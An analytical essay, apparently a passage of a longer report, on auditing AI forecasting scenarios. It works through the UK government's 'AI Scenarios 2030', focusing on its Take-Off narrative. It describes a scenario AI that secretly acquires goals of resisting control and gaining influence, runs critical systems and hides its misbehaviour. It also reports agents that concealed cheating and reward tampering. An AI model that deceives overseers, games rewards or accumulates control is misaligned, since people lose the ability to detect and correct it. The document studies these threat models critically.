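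One reader quoted in the same article, John Wittle, did write about how the AIs would respond to people, and wanted them to respond more as humans would. He objected that the plan treats AIs as enemies until the very end and then expects them to cooperate, which "no moral agent" would do. His objection assumes an AI would react to years of suspicion much as a person would. Mowshowitz disagrees about the game theory, arguing that people will have no leverage once they have handed over control, but doesn't ask where the AI would have got its sense of fairness.

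This may be because people criticize what they know about. Nearly everyone has opinions about presidents and taxes, but few can say what a particular kind of training would make an AI want. Scenario writers who want criticism of their AI's motives will probably have to ask for it specifically.

Mowshowitz takes it as a good sign that many of the objections come in opposite pairs, but this is weak evidence. A scenario can be too optimistic about treaties and too pessimistic about markets at the same time, and complaints from both sides don't show that the truth lies between them.

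### Do the techniques work?

Psychologists and management researchers have tested several ways of organising criticism, although they used business cases, public-health plans and invented puzzles rather than AI scenarios.

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the group's view. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that this led to better decisions than following an expert's advice, though many of the participants were students working on business cases. Real dissent seems to work better. In experiments that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, groups came up with more and better solutions when one member sincerely disagreed than when one played devil's advocate. Playing devil's advocate could also prompt people to think of new arguments for what they already believed. This is a reason to hire someone like Ngo, who was paid to criticise the plan but also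 disagreed with it.

In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. This might counter the preference that Kahneman and Tversky suspected people have for one smooth story of success. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the technique, wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. But the 1989 experiments he cited compared the explanations people gave without testing whether they were correct. The differences also seemed to come from being told that the event was certain, rather than from imagining it in the past.

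Klein and two colleagues later tested the premortem on 178 people judging a plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered their confidence more than listing pros and cons did. That is useful if they had been overconfident, but a good plan would presumably have lost support too. Tetlock's experiments also suggest a risk that people who imagine many detailed failures will come to think all of them likely.

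Intelligence agencies teach set procedures for reducing bias, called structured analytic techniques. In one of the best known, the analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists the possible explanations and marks which evidence counts against each. David Mandel and colleagues tested it in 2018 on 50 British intelligence analysts, some of whom had just been trained in it. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who used no set method.

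Simple arithmetic did much better. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. One small study of one artificial problem can't show that the technique never works. Averaging also wouldn't correct a mistake that all the analysts shared, which is the kind Krier worries about.

### RAND's call for stress tests

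In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues recommended that governments and research funders make independent criticism routine. They want outsiders to red-team the core assumptions of influential AI forecasts, publish how much the results change when the inputs do, and keep checking predictions against events. They compare this to the scrutiny that climate and economic models receive. They also want the work spread across universities, governments and civil society so that it continues if one institution loses interest.

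titotal's critique supports the recommendation. The bug in AI 2027's model was simple enough that Lifland said he should have caught it, but the public learned of it because a volunteer had become annoyed by how widely the scenario was spreading. Somebody with a salary and a deadline could have run the same test before millions of people read the story. For criticism of an AI's motives or a country's politics, independence would matter more than access to the code. Sarma and colleagues took comments on their own report from both Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan, one of the Princeton researchers who expect AI to spread slowly.

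They also want forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They say that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the report, while the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Readers can take this into account, but they can't tell from the disclosure which of the report's assumptions came from the models.

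## How would you audit a scenario from start to finish?

Each of these methods catches some errors and misses others, so an auditor needs several of them. The following procedure was assembled for this reference. No institution has adopted it, and nobody has tested whether it finds more errors than a careful reader would.

1. List the claims. Write down every statement that could turn out false, with its date and any figure.
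2. Mark the load-bearing assumptions. Take each one away and ask whether the ending changes.
3. Ask where each AI's motives came from, whether in its training, its instructions or its situation.
4. List what each advance should change. Name the people who would gain, lose or fight back, and see whether they appear.
5. State inputs and limits for each capability, by asking how it works, what it needs, how fast it is and what limits it.
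6. Check the parts against one another, with anything from simple arithmetic to cross-impact balances.
7. Send the result to critics who do not share the authors' outlook.
8. Write scorable predictions, so that events can correct the scenario later.

The auditor grades each finding by the strength of its evidence. The auditor also records each step that produced no findings, so that readers can distinguish it from a step that was skipped.

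### Five British futures

*AI Scenarios 2030* is a good set of scenarios to audit because British officials are meant to test policies against it. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, published it in June 2026 with the AI Security Institute and the technology department.

The Office starts from critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and could go either way. Its first version, from 2023, had five. Taking only the extremes of each gives 2⁵, or 32, combinations. The Office removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five combinations they found most diverse and informative. For the new version, the Office made job displacement a sixth uncertainty because reviewers thought the 2023 version confused how widely people use AI with what AI does to jobs. It also rewrote the evidence and the stories.

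Each narrative has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The scale spans the plausible range for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI is substantially better than in early 2026.

| Narrative | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
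| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The only future with extremely capable AI is also the one with the worst security. In the first version, however, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), one narrative combined a 5 for capability with a 4 for safety, and another combined a 5 for capability with a 2 for use. The Office merged those two into Take-Off, which has neither combination. An official can therefore no longer test a policy against AI that is safe and outperforms every expert, or against highly capable AI that few people adopt, though the Office admits that the second could happen.

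Take-Off is the narrative to audit because it is the only one whose leading AI has aims of its own. From 2029, the leading systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. America has merged its top AI companies into a public-private partnership, China has nationalised its AI sector, and the two are in an arms race. The American government uses each new system first, its closest intelligence allies get limited access some months later, and the public waits longer still. British growth returns to post-war boom levels, while unemployment exceeds recession levels. The leading AI has secretly acquired goals of resisting control and gaining influence. People have put it in charge of critical systems, and it hides its misbehaviour well enough that they dismiss the warnings.

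### Claims, assumptions and motives

Few of the claims listed in step 1 have numbers. Those that do include a start date of 2029, a public about six months behind the frontier, and a statement that only half of displaced workers find new jobs. Most of the rest use words such as "rapid", "widespread" and "several months". The Government Office for Science also declined to estimate how likely each narrative is. That is normal for a scenario set, but it makes the narratives hard to score.

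Removing assumptions one at a time (step 2) splits Take-Off into two stories. Britain would still have mass unemployment and fast growth if the AI were loyal, and the AI could still be deceiving everyone if firms kept their staff. Both stories depend on AI research automating itself. The story about deception also depends on the arms race, which is why people ignore the warnings. An employment official who finds the deception far-fetched can still use the story about jobs.

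The AI's motives (step 3) are not too human. It isn't proud, frightened or resentful. The Office writes that the AI picked up its goals by accident during training, but doesn't explain how. An annex on the evidence offers two possible explanations. Systems sometimes tamper with their surroundings to increase their reward, and power may be useful to an AI whatever it ultimately wants. But if power is only a means, the AI's ultimate goal decides whether it would bargain, wait or attack, and the Office never states that goal.

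The Hugging Face break-in, a month after publication, supports part of this picture. The agents involved hid their cheating but showed only slight signs of longer-term goals. An AI that conceals misconduct is now easy to believe in, but one that patiently gathers influence for years still needs an explanation.

### What should have changed

In some respects, Take-Off imagines more social change than AI 2027. People campaign for AI rights, many of the young prefer AI companions to human friends, and the purpose of education is no longer clear to schools. But step 4 also reveals two places where the AI has advanced without a matching change in its surroundings.

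One is the job market. Take-Off's passage on jobs repeats much of the passage in Transformation Economy, where AI only matches the average person. In both, half of those displaced find new work, jobs that need a physical presence are "comparatively stable", displacement in manufacturing is growing, and large-scale automation of physical work is "increasingly likely to arrive by 2040". Yet robots handle complex tasks in many industries in Take-Off, while in Transformation Economy they are uncommon outside industrial settings.

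The Office needs to explain why law, liability and public acceptance would hold back robots in particular. It lists such obstacles, and they could set the pace of physical automation however good the robots are. But it also writes that physical and regulatory constraints on adopting AI have mostly "not been an issue" in Take-Off.

The other is growth. British growth averaged about 3% a year in the post-war boom and a little less in the early 2000s, the benchmark for Augmented Growth. In that narrative, the economy could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year. So British growth in 2030 hardly differs between a narrative where AI matches an average person and one where it beats every expert. A fair defence is that the better systems have existed for only a year or so by then, and the Office expects growth to reach "unprecedented levels" later. This finding therefore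 gets the weakest grade, implausibility. It would help if the Office gave a growth rate for each narrative, because its two historical comparisons sound very different but mean nearly the same thing.

### Where is the British government?

In Take-Off, unemployment soars and an AI that nobody can verify runs critical systems. The scenario deliberately has the British government do nothing new about either.

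The Government Office for Science states this rule openly. The five narratives are supposed to leave out any UK policy response, so that a department can add its own policy and see what difference it makes. A department couldn't test a retraining scheme on a story in which every redundant accountant had already been retrained. In its earlier set, the Office went further and called it "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030.

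The government has started to act. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a cabinet committee on AI and a plan to seek an international safety agreement through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also mentions a further £500 million for testing AI and for cyberdefence, and a bill that would require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. The measures do not include a dedicated AI law. Ministers want international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

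Whether the omission is harmless depends on the question. British policy would have little effect on what an American company trains or on whether Washington and Beijing race, so leaving it out barely affects that part of Take-Off. But policy could have a large effect on how many British hospitals and power stations an untrustworthy AI controls, and on what happens to people who lose their jobs, so those parts of the scenario depend heavily on the omission. On balance, it is a simplification rather than a failure of imagination because it is stated openly, provided that summaries of the story state it too. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) summarises all five narratives without mentioning the rule.

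The rule also has a drawback. One of the Office's key findings is that AI could do serious harm "without government intervention". But the Office doesn't tell any narrative both with and without British intervention, so the set can't show how much harm intervention would prevent.

Two other problems are harder to excuse. In Augmented Growth, the Five Eyes countries help establish shared safety standards. Britain is one of the five, so its government has made policy in a narrative that isn't supposed to contain any. This gets the strongest grade, self-contradiction, although one sentence could fix it.

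The more serious problem is too little change. In an annex, the Office assumes that neither regulation nor public backlash has prevented the course of events in any of its scenarios. This assumption covers foreign governments and the public as well as British policy, but a department can test its own plans without assuming that other governments and the public stand still. In Take-Off, mass protests change nothing. The story also has no election, although the parliament elected in 2024 has to end by the summer of 2029, just as the leading AI overtakes human experts. The Office could let voters throw out a government without describing what the next one does.

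### Capabilities and contradictions

Most of Take-Off's capabilities pass step 5. People hand critical systems over to the AI, so it doesn't need some unexplained means of seizing them. New drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which are faster than ever but remain a bottleneck.

The account of self-improvement is weaker. In the two narratives with middling capability, AI automates much of AI research, but returns diminish because computing power and good data run short. In Take-Off, automated research leads to rapid improvement instead. Take-Off explains how companies get enough data: they spend billions on synthetic data and pay people to record their screens while they work. It doesn't explain how research gets enough computing power, which is still scarce enough to limit adoption. The whole narrative depends on rapid improvement, so this gap deserves another paragraph.

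The passage on the arms race comes closest to unconstrained magic. The Office writes that even a small lead in AI could leave an adversary "blind and defenceless through cyberwarfare", but it doesn't explain how long this would take, what it would require or what the victim's own AI would be doing. Buterin made much the same complaint about AI 2027.

The auditor also finds a problem with the claim that a small lead is enough to disarm a rival when checking the scenario's parts against one another (step 6). America is ahead, and its millions of AI workers are extending its lead, but the scenario doesn't explain why America hasn't disarmed China or why China didn't strike first while it still could. Fear of nuclear retaliation might be the reason, but nobody in the story mentions it. The scenario is therefore missing a step, though this doesn't prove that it contradicts itself.

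Other consistency checks find nothing. Take-Off's scores match its text and its chart. The public's six-month wait fits the two delays of "several months" if each lasts about three. Growth and mass unemployment can coexist because the rich spend more and companies invest heavily, so the money is accounted for. (Slow Burn is less tidy: its score for access is 3 in the narrative and 2 in an annex.)

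### Take-Off and the AI of late 2026

The Government Office for Science describes the Take-Off narrative as a rapid acceleration of current trends, so how far today's AI is from Take-Off's depends on what the current trend is. The Office gives two versions. In its introduction, the length of software task that AI can complete about half the time rises from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. In an annex, it gives a doubling time of about seven months.

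Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives tasks of about ten working weeks by January 2029, while the faster rate gives about sixteen working years. An AI that could do sixteen years of a programmer's work unaided sounds much more like Take-Off than like a continuation of existing trends. The Office rightly warns that this measure covers only certain kinds of task and that its scenarios don't simply extend one benchmark, but it should still say which trend Take-Off is supposed to exceed.

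In March 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours, which is near the top of what its tasks can measure. Mowshowitz quotes that estimate in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* and adds that no model scores well when it must succeed 95% of the time, because they all fail some tasks, including quick ones. Errors are "exceptionally rare" in Take-Off, and this evidence suggests that models have further to go in reliability than in raw ability to match that scenario.

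Two other parts of Take-Off have already begun. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November that companies are using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. It believes, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham read these passages to a committee of MPs, and one of them, Byrne (2026), published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The Institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

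American control over access has also begun. On 12 June 2026, three days before the scenarios came out, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees in America. It makes Take-Off's rationing more believable, but it also undermines the assumption in the high-adoption narratives, including Take-Off, that Britain keeps its access to foreign models.

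The AI of late 2026 is a bigger problem for the milder scenarios. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI in 2030 is still "limited at producing novel insights". Less than four months after publication, an AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture with what a specialist called a completely new construction. The Office can still say that AI lacks original ideas in fields where nobody can check an answer automatically, but the claim as written predicted too little change, and events have contradicted it. The rest of Slow Burn could still hold, because its weak growth comes mainly from law, liability and public opposition.

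### Critics and predictions

The Government Office for Science did much of step 7 itself. Thirteen departments and agencies took part in its workshops, and it thanks 16 outside experts for advice or review. They include a founder of Google DeepMind, several economists, and academics who study AI risk, so they are unlikely to agree about everything. But the list includes nobody from a trade union or a Chinese institution, although job losses and China matter in every narrative. The Office doesn't publish the reviewers' comments, so outsiders can see only a few of the changes that resulted, such as the separate score for jobs.

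The health department then adapted the set for its own use and tested the results on clinicians, regulators and people in the AI industry. The department treated highly capable AI as a certainty and dropped both slow narratives. One of Slow Burn's intended users therefore chose not to use it, but this also means the department hasn't checked how well its plans would work if progress stalled.

For step 8, the auditor has to turn vague claims into ones that somebody can score. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes a forecast that can be scored because it includes a test, a number and a date. In early 2025, security researchers extended the trend on SWE-bench Verified and predicted that scores would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026, which proved largely right.

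The auditor could rewrite three of Take-Off's claims like this:

- By the end of 2028, the American government has used a leading company's best model for at least three months while keeping it from the public.
- Throughout 2029, the best downloadable model is at least a year behind the best closed one, by Epoch AI's estimate.
- In 2030, the British economy grows by at least 3% and unemployment exceeds 8.5%.

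The auditor has to choose the thresholds. British unemployment peaked at about 8.5% after the 2008 crash and at nearly 12% in 1984, so "above recession levels" could mean above either figure. The auditor should take the same care with amounts of money. The British government used to say that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030, and now says £120 billion. The larger figure came from research that Google had commissioned (Stan, 2026, *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*). The Office didn't put probabilities on its predictions, so several people should do so for each one before its date arrives.

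Take-Off's most alarming claim is that its AI conceals its goals so well that every incident looks isolated and every fix appears to work. Finding no evidence of a plot would therefore fit Take-Off about as well as it would fit a world where the AI is harmless, so nobody can score the claim until someone can read an AI's goals more directly.

### Which methods catch which failures

The table below covers the cases reported in earlier sections and leaves out this audit. "Documented catch" means somebody used the method and found that failure in a real scenario or exercise. "Plausible use" means somebody could use the method to find the failure, but no reported case shows this.

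The column for overly human motives has no documented case of anyone catching this error in a scenario. The investigation of the Hugging Face agents came closest because it corrected a guess about what real AIs had wanted, but it did so by reading transcripts, not by checking a scenario.

| Method | Overly human motives | Too little change | Unconstrained magic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring against events | Known blind spot: a scorecard can't grade a hidden goal | Documented catch: Kokotajlo's 2021 story expected technology companies' politics to stay the same | Plausible use, once the dates arrive |
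| Wargames | Plausible use: dice can choose the AI's goals | Documented catch: RAND's players saw that defenders would need AI too | Known blind spot: the umpire decides what superintelligence can do |
| Asking what happens next | Known blind spot: the writer has to choose the AI's goals first | Plausible use: it would have exposed the missing anti-AI candidate in AI 2027 | Documented catch: a draft of AI 2040 relied on inspection technology that didn't exist |
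| Cross-impact balances | Known blind spot, for the same reason | Documented catch, in climate scenarios: the missing high-carbon futures | Known blind spot: the scores leave out cost and time |
| Outside critics | Plausible use, but critics seldom raise it | Documented catch: Buterin's objection exposed a missing step in AI 2027 | Documented catch: titotal found little science behind diamond nanobots |
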